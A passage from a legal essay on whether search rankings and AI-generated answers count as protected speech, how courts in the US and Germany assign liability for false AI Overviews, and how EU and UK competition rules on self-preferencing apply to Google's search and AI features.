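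Those who consider search rankings opinions reply that people chose what the algorithm measures. Google's engineers decided that links from prominent sites should count, and the company's guide for raters contains many pages of views about what makes a source trustworthy. Google can tell users that political leanings don't affect its rankings while its lawyers call the rankings opinions, because an opinion about quality need not be political. The reply is less convincing for software that only predicts what a person will click on, which Kagan declined to address.

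The Supreme Court has sometimes let the state force a business to host others' speech. It allowed California to make a shopping centre admit people handing out leaflets, and Congress to make law schools admit military recruiters. Kagan distinguished these cases because neither the shopping centre nor the schools' recruiting services were expressing anything, so the visitors altered no message. Requiring a search engine to reorder its results does alter what it presents. Still, Furman thought that results a company displays to advance its own commercial interests might count as commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily.

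Market power is the strongest challenge to the rule against rebalancing. In the *Turner* cases of the 1990s, the Supreme Court agreed that cable companies exercise editorial discretion but upheld a federal rule that made them carry local television stations. A cable company controlled the wire into the home and could silence a station. Some scholars would treat search engines the same way. Furman replied that Baidu couldn't silence anyone, because its users could reach Google or Bing with a click. That was a good answer for Baidu in New York, but it is weaker for Google because a federal court found in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in general search.

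Kagan gave a better answer to the objection from market power. She distinguished the cable rule, which was meant to keep local broadcasters in business whatever their opinions, from the Texas law, which was meant to change the mix of opinions. By that reasoning, a law that barred a search engine from favouring its own shopping service might well survive, but one that required it to show as many conservative pages as liberal ones almost certainly would not.

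Another objection is that free speech exists partly so that citizens can hear many views, so a company that secretly narrows what they see seems to harm the people the First Amendment should serve. Kagan agreed that citizens are right to want access to a wide range of views, and named competition law as one way to protect it. But users' legal right to receive information is a right against the government, so they can object if officials choose Google's ranking but can't demand a particular ranking from Google. Broadcasting was an exception for decades under the Fairness Doctrine.

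This reply settles who may decide what counts as balanced, but hidden slant can still do harm. It is also a weaker argument against requiring companies to disclose how their systems work, since they can still make their own choices after disclosure. Kagan did not rule out duties to explain moderation decisions, and said that lower courts should ask whether such duties unduly burden expression.

### Whether anyone is speaking in an AI answer

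The minimum-wage answer looks more like speech than a ranking does, because it is written in sentences and contains claims and reasons. But Google's engineers at least chose the criteria for a ranking, whereas no person chose the words "job losses" over "slower hiring" or knew that the answer would exist.

The first prominent ruling on this problem came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that the company's chatbots had abused him and made him dependent on them. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects books and video games.

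In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" and that she was not prepared to hold that they are speech "at this stage", Futurism reported. She also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' output, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman finds this combination strange because the output users would be receiving as speech might not be speech.

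Conway's ruling left the question open for a later stage, and a single trial judge's preliminary view binds no other court. Critics have read too much into it. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling missed the mark, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls its analysis cursory. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so the case is unlikely to produce a final answer, but other cases may. In one, OpenAI has raised the First Amendment against a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

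Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had already argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what AI produces. Volokh restated this position in *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Their argument rests partly on the rights of a model's developers, who decide what kinds of answers it should give, and partly on those of its users, who have a right to receive information and may use the output in their own speech. They don't claim that the model itself has rights. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports their argument. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, without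 considering whether the foreign senders had any.

Peter Salib reached the opposite conclusion in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that protected speech needs a speaker who has rights and is communicating something, and that AI output has no such speaker. The model has no rights. Asking a question doesn't make the user the author of the answer, just as it wouldn't if a person had replied. The developers built a system that can produce almost any opinion, including many they never thought of or would reject, so its answers no more express their views than a child's remarks express her parents' views. He accepts that AI output can help people speak and learn, and that this deserves some protection, but he would let the government regulate AI output more freely than a newspaper.

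Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the Supreme Court protects video games even though what appears on the screen depends on what the player does. They add that protected expression doesn't need a precise message. Salib distinguishes games because their designers created the story and characters to convey something in particular. He seems right about an individual sentence in an AI's answer, because it is hard to name anyone at the company who expressed the view that a higher minimum wage "could" rather than "will" cost jobs. He is less convincing about the rules behind the sentence. If a company instructs its model to set out both sides of political questions and give no verdict, identifiable people have made an editorial decision. A law requiring the model to give verdicts, or to favour one side, would override that decision.

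Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) took a position between the two camps at a September 2026 briefing in Congress, transcribed by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). She said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but that neither "it's all speech" nor "none of it is" can be right. Under an approach like hers, a court would look at the particular choice that a law regulates. The system prompt that told Grok to ignore criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump would look like editing. The pro-government lean that Chinese newspaper scripts gave to some models would not, because nobody at the AI companies appears to have chosen it. As in *Zhang*, the law would then protect deliberate slant more than accidental slant.

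A ruling on social media feeds bears indirectly on the question. On August 6, 2026, a federal judge in San Jose rejected technology companies' First Amendment challenges to a California law against addictive feeds for minors. EPIC (2026) welcomed the decision. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked it for protecting a platform's choice to block a post but not its choice to recommend one. Several state courts have made a similar distinction in suits against TikTok, according to the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's technology law journal. If courts continue to make this distinction, a chatbot that simply told users what they wanted to hear might have less First Amendment protection than one that followed a published policy on political questions.

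In July a Delaware state judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck pursue Google over false statements its AI had made about him, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. Calling an AI answer speech would not end such a case, because defamation law applies to speech. Google would also lack an advantage it had in *Search King*, because nobody can prove a ranking false, while some factual statements in AI answers are provably wrong. A lack of balance is still closer to a ranking, because a court can check whether a study estimated 50,000 lost jobs but has no similar test for how many sentences the study deserved.

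Users' rights may turn out to be the strongest basis for protecting AI answers, because they don't depend on finding an author. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that without protection the government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. A general duty of balance would take away chatbots that people chose for their point of view, though it looks milder because it would add views instead of removing them. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), which attacks the Federal Trade Commission's proposal on AI accuracy as a threat to editorial freedom, cites one such chatbot, Truthly, which advertises its Catholic outlook.

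Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that letting officials decide what answers a model may give would be clearly worse than protecting it. He is probably right about the outcome for a law that prescribed political balance, even if Salib is right about authorship. In *Moody*, the Court rejected the government's aim of correcting the mix of opinions, and users could object to that aim no matter who wrote the answer. Salib's argument matters more for laws with other aims, such as preventing suicides or stopping a model from helping someone make a weapon.

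The editorial argument may also weaken a company's defence under Section 230, which shields internet services from liability for other people's content. In *Richards*, Google argued both that its rankings were its own protected expression and that Section 230 barred the state-law claims. Urbanski accepted the Section 230 argument and did not need to decide the other. Google can make both arguments about a list of links, because it chose the order and others wrote the pages. But the more a company insists that an AI answer is its own expression, the harder it becomes to attribute the words to anyone else.

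## The passive intermediary and liability for AI answers

Google's Section 230 argument in *Richards* depends on the passive meaning of "neutral". The law protects passive services because a search engine liable for every page in its results would have to check billions of pages or drop any that might bring a lawsuit. The author of a libel is therefore liable for it and the intermediary mostly is not, an arrangement that works only if there is an author to sue.

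### Section 230 and "neutral tools"

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that removed nothing would have been safer from liability. Section 230 reversed this by barring anyone from treating an internet service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

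The statute does not require a platform to be politically neutral to qualify for protection, though American politicians sometimes claim that it does. A service can moderate as heavily or as lopsidedly as it likes, and it loses protection only for content it helps to create.

The best-known attempt to draw that line is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them by their answers. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect these questions or the matching, because the site had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. It did protect an open comment box in which users wrote whatever they wanted. The judges called features like the comment box neutral tools, and gave an ordinary search engine as another example: if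 someone searches for a "white roommate", the search engine has not added to any illegality. (Roommates.com won in the end, when the same court held in 2012 that housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a flatmate.)

*Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019) involved something closer to what an AI answer does. A group of locksmiths complained that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo filled their maps with scam businesses that pretended to be local. Some scammers gave a false address and others only a vague location, which the search engines converted into a pin on the map. The locksmiths argued that the search engines had created the pins themselves. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, because the pins came from the scammers' information and the software treated honest and dishonest locksmiths alike.

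If an AI Overview repeated a false address from a scammer's page, Google could argue that it had only translated the address into a sentence, much as it had once translated such addresses into map pins. If the model instead combined two pages and attributed a dishonest locksmith's criminal record to an honest one, neither page would contain that claim, so it is hard to identify another "information content provider" as its source. The minimum-wage answer falls between these cases if only its wording and arrangement are the model's own.

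The Supreme Court discussed the problem in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) without resolving it. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Their lawyer argued that a recommendation is the platform's own act, separate from the video. Google answered that every website has to arrange its material somehow. Justice Clarence Thomas asked why the recommendations should matter if the algorithm treated terrorist videos the same way as cooking videos, which is a version of the neutral-tools argument.

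Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that the phrase "neutral tools" does not appear in the statute. Section 230 covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a company might well argue that an AI summary is a digest. But Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond digesting and would not be protected. His remark is not binding, and the Court sent the case back without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI.

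American courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects even a platform's recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's selection of videos is its own expression, Section 230 cannot protect it as someone else's. Another appeals court, in a 2025 case against Meta, held that Section 230 does protect recommendation algorithms. By the Philadelphia court's reasoning, a company that called an AI answer its own speech would forfeit Section 230 protection for that answer.

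An AI company without Section 230 protection can still win in court. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025 under ordinary defamation law. Her reasons included ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes and the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

### The European test

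European law makes neutrality a condition of protection much more openly. In *Google France* (2010), Louis Vuitton and others objected that Google let advertisers, including sellers of imitations, use their trademarks as keywords. The EU's Court of Justice held that Google could rely on the exemption for hosts, services that store information for their users, only if its role was neutral, meaning that its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive" and showed a lack of knowledge or control of the data. Google could lose the exemption by helping to write the advertisements, but not merely by taking payment for them.

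In 2011 the court applied the test to eBay and held that it took an active role if it helped sellers promote their offers or present them better. In 2021 it held that YouTube did not become active merely by indexing videos automatically and recommending some to users. A service can therefore do a fair amount of sorting and stay protected.

The Digital Services Act of 2022 keeps this approach. It has separate exemptions for services that transmit information, store it temporarily or host it. A host loses its exemption if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly, whereas Section 230 generally continues to protect an American service after a complaint. The exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service itself. The Act classes search engines as intermediaries without specifying which of the three exemptions applies to them.

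AI answers fit the wording of the old test awkwardly. A model writes its answers automatically and by technical means, and nobody at the company reads them first. But the test was meant to identify services that lacked knowledge or control of other people's data, and an AI service composes new sentences rather than only handling such data.

### The Munich judgment

In May 2026 Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled on this for AI Overviews. The claimants were a publishing house and a related publisher of books and magazines. When someone typed the name of their online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". In January, users who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes".

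One version then stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It accused the publishers of luring customers into subscription traps, demanding money from people who had already paid, and often changing names to make themselves hard to trace. Another version added that the publishing house billed people based on telephone calls that never took place. Both versions advised readers on what to do.

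The model had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning that did not mention them, and none of the linked pages connected them with the companies it named. The publishers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so they used its online form. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the text had changed and included a warning not to mistake the publishers for a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

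Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically and was liable, if at all, only for failing to remove an obvious violation after a complaint. German case law applies that rule to search engines that merely make pages findable. But a search engine is directly liable for content that a reasonable average user would think it has adopted as its own.

The judges found that the overviews were Google's own statements. The model had summarised and assessed the pages in its own words, and no source had the same structure of summary, warning signs and advice. More importantly, some claims appeared in none of the sources. The judges attributed the results to Google because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

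The court also explained why two earlier rulings of Germany's highest civil court didn't help Google. A 2018 ruling had limited search engines' duties because nobody could use the internet without them and because they have no contact with the people who write the pages they list. But people can find pages without an AI Overview, and Google can compare the overview with its sources without contacting anyone. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the first point as a contrast between convenience and necessity.

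In the other ruling, from 2013, the highest court held that forming Google's autocomplete suggestions from users' searches was not purely technical, automatic and passive, but that Google became liable only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges thought that an AI Overview went well beyond autocomplete because it answers a question rather than suggesting one.

Google's lawyers also argued that the links showed users that the overview rested on other people's pages, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. They compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, where a headline that makes a complete claim can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. They added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone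 had to check every link.

The judges' reply on warnings was narrower than some summaries suggest. They noted that the overview itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so they did not decide whether a prominent warning beside the text would have protected Google. The comparison with headlines suggests that a general notice elsewhere on the page would do little to protect it. The Georgia judge gave ChatGPT's warnings more weight, but in that case the only known reader had recognized the claim as false.

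The judges treated some of the statements, including the one about dubious practices, as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims. They accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of opinion, but gave it less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm rather than a person's conviction and rested on a false connection with other companies. The reasoning about the algorithm is close to Salib's argument about authorship, although the judges used it only to weigh two interests and did not deny protection altogether.

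The court refused to apply the Digital Services Act's exemption for hosts because the judges thought it might have left the publishers with nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims, and Google could have ignored any violation that was not obvious. The court added that the Act lets national courts order a service to stop a violation whether or not the exemption applies.

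The court issued an interim injunction that bars Google from making or spreading eight listed claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, as the overviews had presented them. The order isn't limited to Germany, and each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The publishers did not ask for damages in these proceedings. Because they had complained, the court left open whether Google would have had to check the text before anyone did. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), a post on an Oxford law blog, describes the falsehood as ordinary and the theory of liability as unusual.

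### The Berlin judgment

Four days later LG Berlin II (2026), one of Berlin's regional courts, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. A perfume company wanted Google to stop mentioning its trademarks in certain AI Overviews and AI Mode answers. When a user asked for "scent twins" of one of its perfumes, Google's AI listed sellers of cheaper imitations and linked to their sites.

EU trademark law required the claimant to show that Google had used the marks in its own commercial communication and had control over that use, and the court found neither. It held that a reasonably attentive user would recognise the AI text as "a new search result format" that summarises other people's pages, and would not expect Google to create content of its own. It also held that Google had no determining influence on the text's content, because that depended on which published information matched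 the query. A claim under unfair competition law also failed, because Google does not compete with perfume sellers and the imitators did not pay it for the mentions.

The weakest part of the ruling is the finding that Google does not influence the choice of sources, because Google itself says its systems select them. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* makes a similar objection, that Google picks the model and sets how it structures its replies. The judges were more convincing when they said that nothing showed Google favouring sites that advertised with it, which mattered more to a trademark claim.

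The two courts also viewed users differently. The Berlin judges stressed that users know they are reading a summary, while the Munich judges stressed that users have no reason to check it. Both may be right, because someone can know that a text is a summary and still believe it.

Lawyers disagree about how far the rulings conflict. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that they are compatible, because the text in the Berlin case stayed close to its sources while the text in the Munich case went beyond them. That distinction would be sensible, and it resembles the one between the map pin and the invented criminal record. But the Berlin court's reasoning went further than the facts of its case. The court wrote that users would see the text as a summary even if the text did not expressly refer to its source, and it did not consider what should happen when the summary is wrong.

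Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the Berlin approach is preferable because it is closer to the traditional European distinction between publishers and intermediaries. It also cites in support an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which deals with transparency and does not treat the provider as the author of every output. The argument from the code seems weak, because a code about transparency need not determine who is liable for a false statement.

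For false claims about people and companies, the Munich reasoning has so far had more influence. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes a 24 September order by the regional court in Aachen. AI Mode had shown users statements that a doctor, until recently a professor at a university hospital, had been suspended and convicted of a crime. The person convicted was another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he found out, and Google declined to act. The court followed the Munich reasoning and banned the statements, noting that Google could have found the mistake by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI.

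Both this order and the Munich judgment are interim decisions by lower courts. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal against the Munich ruling, according to *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026). It said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. Neither the Munich nor the Berlin case appears to have produced an appeal decision by early December.

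### Liable for falsehoods, free to be one-sided

German media regulators have also treated AI search answers as the provider's own content, but under the rules the courts applied, this makes Google liable only for statements that are unlawful anyway. The Munich order does not require Google to give the publishers' side, mention satisfied customers or weigh good reviews against bad ones. The judges repeated the usual German rule that people must generally put up with true statements of fact, even damaging ones.

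The court also refused to ban the statement that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. This statement did not appear in the overviews, though a reader might have inferred it. The court can ban an implied message only if it is a factual claim that the text forces on the reader. Much of the slant in AI answers comes from milder suggestion, as in the minimum-wage answer, which has a careful estimate on only one side.

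No one would be in a good position to sue, either. The rights at stake in the Munich and Aachen cases belong to particular people and companies, and the law does not protect a policy's reputation. If the answer invented a quotation from a named economist, she could probably have the quotation removed, but that might make the answer more lopsided.

The regional court in Frankfurt had applied the same limit in September 2025, when plastic surgeons sued over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges dismissed the case because the text was not false when read as a whole, but they thought a false overview might breach competition law.

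Liability could also slant AI answers. Grünecker warns that it may lead companies to moderate too restrictively. After rulings like Munich's, Google might have its model say less about anyone likely to complain, and companies with lawyers complain more effectively than their customers do. For example, an AI Overview might become vague about a real subscription trap.

A company could also try to recover its passive status by having its model quote pages and attribute every claim to one of them. That would strengthen its defence in both Germany and the United States, and readers could more easily see who said what. But an answer could still be one-sided, for example if it quoted three pages that all opposed a higher minimum wage.

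## Equal treatment of websites under competition law

Owners of websites left out of AI answers complain of unequal treatment. They cannot use the law that helped the Munich publishers, because omitting a site doesn't libel it. Website owners complained of unequal treatment in search rankings long before AI Overviews existed. American courts rejected those complaints, partly because they treated ranking as speech. Competition authorities in Brussels and London have been more receptive, mostly to complaints about self-preferencing, in which a company ranks or displays its own service above its rivals'.

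### The argument over search neutrality

Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued for regulating search engines in *Federal Search Commission?* (2008). They reasoned that whoever controls the ranking can influence which businesses find customers and which speakers find an audience. They doubted that competition would prevent abuse, because few companies can afford to build a good search engine and users don't notice when a page they have never heard of is missing. Because publishing the ranking formula would help spammers, Bracha and Pasquale suggested that officials could examine it in confidence.

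Businesses also wanted regulation. Adam Raff, who co-founded the British price-comparison site Foundem, helped popularise the phrase "search neutrality" in a 2009 *New York Times* article. Foundem had dropped far down Google's rankings in 2006, and Google had its own price-comparison service.

James Grimmelmann, another legal scholar, replied in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) that a search engine exists to treat pages unequally. Someone looking for a plumber in Leeds has no use for a list in which every page that mentions plumbing has the same chance of coming first. Grimmelmann examined eight possible meanings of search neutrality, including equality, objectivity and relevance, and thought none gave regulators a sound rule. A regulator enforcing a duty to rank by relevance, for example, would need its own view of which plumber was most relevant.

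He later proposed a narrower standard in *Speech Engines* (2014), which compares a search engine to an adviser. An adviser may prefer one plumber to another, but betrays the client by recommending one the adviser considers worse. The standard suits AI answers because a chatbot's reply reads like advice. But it would be hard to enforce, because it depends on what the company believed, and outsiders see only the answer.

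Grimmelmann's objection is strong against a duty to give all sites an equal place. It is weaker against a duty to ignore particular facts, such as who owns a site or whether it buys advertisements, because a search engine can be very selective without considering either. Regulators have mostly imposed duties to ignore such facts.

### The American inquiry and *Google Shopping*

The US Federal Trade Commission investigated Google for about 19 months and voted unanimously in January 2013 to close its inquiry into search bias. Rivals had complained that Google displayed its own shopping and local results in prominent boxes and changed its algorithm to demote competing sites. The commissioners accepted that some rivals had lost traffic, but concluded that Google had made the changes mainly to improve its results. Google did promise to let websites keep their content out of its shopping, travel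 and local services while still appearing in ordinary search. Publishers now want a similar choice over AI Overviews.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, took a harsher view of similar conduct. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for how it promoted its comparison-shopping service. Google had put that service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the results page. Google's algorithms for demoting low-quality sites pushed rival comparison services down but did not apply to its own. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page of results.

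The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in the Google Shopping case in September 2024. Google had broken the law because rival comparison-shopping services depended on traffic from Google that they couldn't replace, users concentrated on the first few results, and showing its own service in a prominent box while demoting rivals could shut them out. The court did not hold that a dominant company may never favour its own products. To comply with the European Commission's original decision, Google had let rival services bid for places in the box, so equal treatment in practice meant an equal chance to buy space.

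### The Digital Markets Act

Foundem complained to the Commission in 2009, nearly fifteen years before the final judgment. The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022 partly to avoid such delays. The Act places fixed duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates. Article 6(5), which has bound Google since March 2024, forbids gatekeepers from ranking, indexing or crawling their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies.

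On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaching that article and €430 million for restrictions in its app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission's formal decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), names Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games.

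PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes the Commission's test, which is met when Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results, and Google treats its own more favourably. A unit on the results page can be distinct because of what users do there, such as comparing offers before a purchase, or because its content comes from a pre-selected pool rather than, in principle, from all websites. Google's solitaire game counted as distinct because Google wrote it and users play it on the page. The sports panel did because it relied mainly on licensed data.

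The Commission interpreted ranking to include how often a service appears, how much information Google shows about it, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it. Google can therefore breach Article 6(5) by giving a rival a plain link while giving its own service a calendar, a map and prices. The Commission also did not have to show that anyone had suffered harm, which makes the article much easier to enforce than the law applied in *Google Shopping*.

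The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, either by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the advantages its own services receive. Google had already begun testing changes for shopping, hotels and flights, which the Commission called substantial progress. Industry groups welcomed the decision in a *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) but complained that nobody had settled how compliance would work in practice.

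The decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google has made proposals for applying the decision's principles to them, and the Commission said in July that talks would continue. PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* found no timeline for those talks. It also cited earlier reports that the Commission was concerned about Google using its own language model to write the most prominent summary on the page.

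Whether the Act's ban on self-preferencing applies to an AI Overview depends largely on whether the overview is a distinct service or another form of search result. Google's parent company, Alphabet, pointed out in the case that the Act's definition of search results includes direct answers. The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but judged each unit by its functions and sources. Under that approach, an overview that summarises pages from across the web and links to them looks like part of the search engine, so the ban might not prevent Google from putting it on top. An AI Mode answer that compares hotel prices from data feeds and lets the user choose dates looks much more like the services for which Google was fined. AI Mode could therefore count as search for some questions and as a separate service for others.

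### Britain's fair-ranking requirement

British rules explicitly cover Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to write rules for Google alone. The CMA imposed a fair-ranking requirement on 17 June 2026, and Google has until 17 December to comply, according to its fact sheet *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026).

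The text of the rule is in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Google must rank and present unpaid results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". It must not take into account whether a publisher, which here means anyone who puts content on the web:

- advertises on Google
- has any other commercial or contractual arrangement with Google
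- has kept its content out of Google's AI features or other services outside general search
- has exercised its legal rights against Google

Google must also apply the same objective criteria to its own services and to equivalent services from others.

The CMA does not define "objective". Companies including Skyscanner and Trainline asked for criteria that outsiders could verify, but the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the decision that explains the rule, says the word's plain meaning is clear enough. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* give relevance, quality and the user's context as examples, but Google still decides what quality means. The word therefore seems to require criteria that serve the user's query and apply to everyone. This is less than many people would expect, because a criterion can meet that standard and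 still help Google. If Google ranked video sites by audience size, for example, it would apply the same criterion to all of them and YouTube would come first.

#### What the rule covers

The rule applies to the ranking and presentation of unpaid search results within AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also applies to where ordinary links appear relative to AI features, so Google needs an objective reason for putting an AI Overview above them. It does not apply to advertisements or to the internal design of Google's other search features. For example, Google may fill its flights box entirely with its own data, but it must position the box by the same criteria it uses for other services.

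The fair-ranking rule covers only AI features within general search. It appears not to cover the Gemini assistant, because the CMA classed Gemini as a service outside general search in a related decision on publishers' content. Someone who asks AI Mode and Gemini the same question could therefore receive similar answers, but the rule would apply only to the one from AI Mode.

Google's duty to treat its own services and others' alike does not apply to new search and AI features for up to six months, if Google strictly needs that time to test where they belong on the page. The Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, said the exemption gives Google too much freedom while AI is changing search so quickly, according to Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent*.

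#### Notice and complaints

Google must explain publicly how it ranks results. It must give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to, such as a new spam policy, and 15 days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. It does not have to announce small everyday improvements or reveal information that would help people manipulate the results.

A publisher can ask Google to reconsider a manual action, such as a penalty for spam, and should normally receive a substantive reply within 14 business days. If Google has manually excluded the site from its index, the publisher can also use an alternative dispute-settlement procedure.

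Publishers can send feedback about a broader ranking change if they think it may harm a British market in a way that does not reflect the change's purpose. Google must report the feedback to the CMA if at least 50 publishers respond within 30 business days of the change taking full effect. The CMA may then discuss remedies with Google. But the process excludes feedback solely about one publisher's position relative to another's. A small site that AI Overviews stopped citing after an automatic update would probably have to find other sites with the same problem and show that the change had affected a whole market.

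Google obtained several changes to the draft. The CMA had proposed an independent audit of Google's starting position. In the final version, Google submits an implementation plan instead, and the CMA expects Google to explain how AI Overviews and AI Mode will avoid discrimination. The CMA had also wanted Google to investigate whether its own policies distorted markets, but now assesses the effects on markets itself. The CMA can still demand information, commission expert reports or open an investigation.

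#### Objections from both sides

Auer and Oliveira Neto (2026), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, criticize the draft with arguments similar to Grimmelmann's. They argue that search is valuable because it selects and combines information, and that the CMA had no direct evidence that individual ranking decisions were unfair. They also expect the duties to be hard to apply to machine-learning systems.

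They argue more broadly that if a regulator wrongly permits a harmful practice, high profits may attract competitors who eventually correct it. By the same argument, if the regulator wrongly bans a useful practice, companies may invest elsewhere and the improvement may never come. This is a reason for caution about design rules, but a weaker reason against requiring Google to ignore whether a publisher advertises, because that requirement seems unlikely to prevent a useful invention.

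Movement for an Open Web, which campaigns against large platforms' control of the web, thought the draft was too weak. According to the CMA, it supported the independent audit and said the exemption for new features should not let Google innovate in ways that exclude rivals. The group also wanted Google to place links to human-written pages above AI Overviews and argued that consistent criteria can still be unfair.

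The two sides disagree most about how to interpret a fall in clicks. Auer and Oliveira Neto argue that an answer above the links saves users time, and that any lost traffic can be the result of fair competition. Movement for an Open Web argues that the AI Overview is a Google product that competes with the pages beneath it. Both descriptions can be true of the same overview. But the time-saving argument is less convincing when the summary depends on the page it replaces, because a publisher that loses its readers may stop paying for the work that Google summarises.

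### From search neutrality to assistant neutrality

Assistant neutrality, the equivalent idea for chatbots, concerns the two points that Anita Srinivasan identified: which assistant answers first, and how it builds and attributes its answer. The European Commission has so far done more about the first. In July 2026 it specified how Google must open Android features to rival AI services (European Commission, 2026). It also specified how Google must share anonymised search data with other search engines. AI chatbots that offer search are also eligible for this data, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. Google appealed against the data-sharing order in September and warned of irreversible harm (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

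These measures help chatbots compete with Google but do not require chatbots to treat websites equally. The Commission could impose that duty on a chatbot by designating it under the Digital Markets Act, either as a search engine or as a virtual assistant. The Act defines a virtual assistant broadly, as software that handles questions or tasks and, in response, gives access to other services or controls devices.

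The search-engine route became more plausible on 31 August, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued for this in 2023 because a chatbot with web access can search "in principle, all websites", the phrase in that Act's definition (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). The Digital Markets Act relies on a definition with the same phrase. The designation brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits, but it does not ban self-preferencing or make OpenAI a gatekeeper.

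### What a ranking is inside an AI answer

Suppose someone asks Google where to compare hotel prices in Lisbon. The AI Overview is one paragraph drawn from three pages: an independent comparison site, a newspaper's travel section and Google's own hotel service. A list of links would put one of these pages first, but in a paragraph each can be prominent in a different way. The comparison site might supply most of the facts, the newspaper might get the first link, and Google's hotel service might be the only one named in the text.

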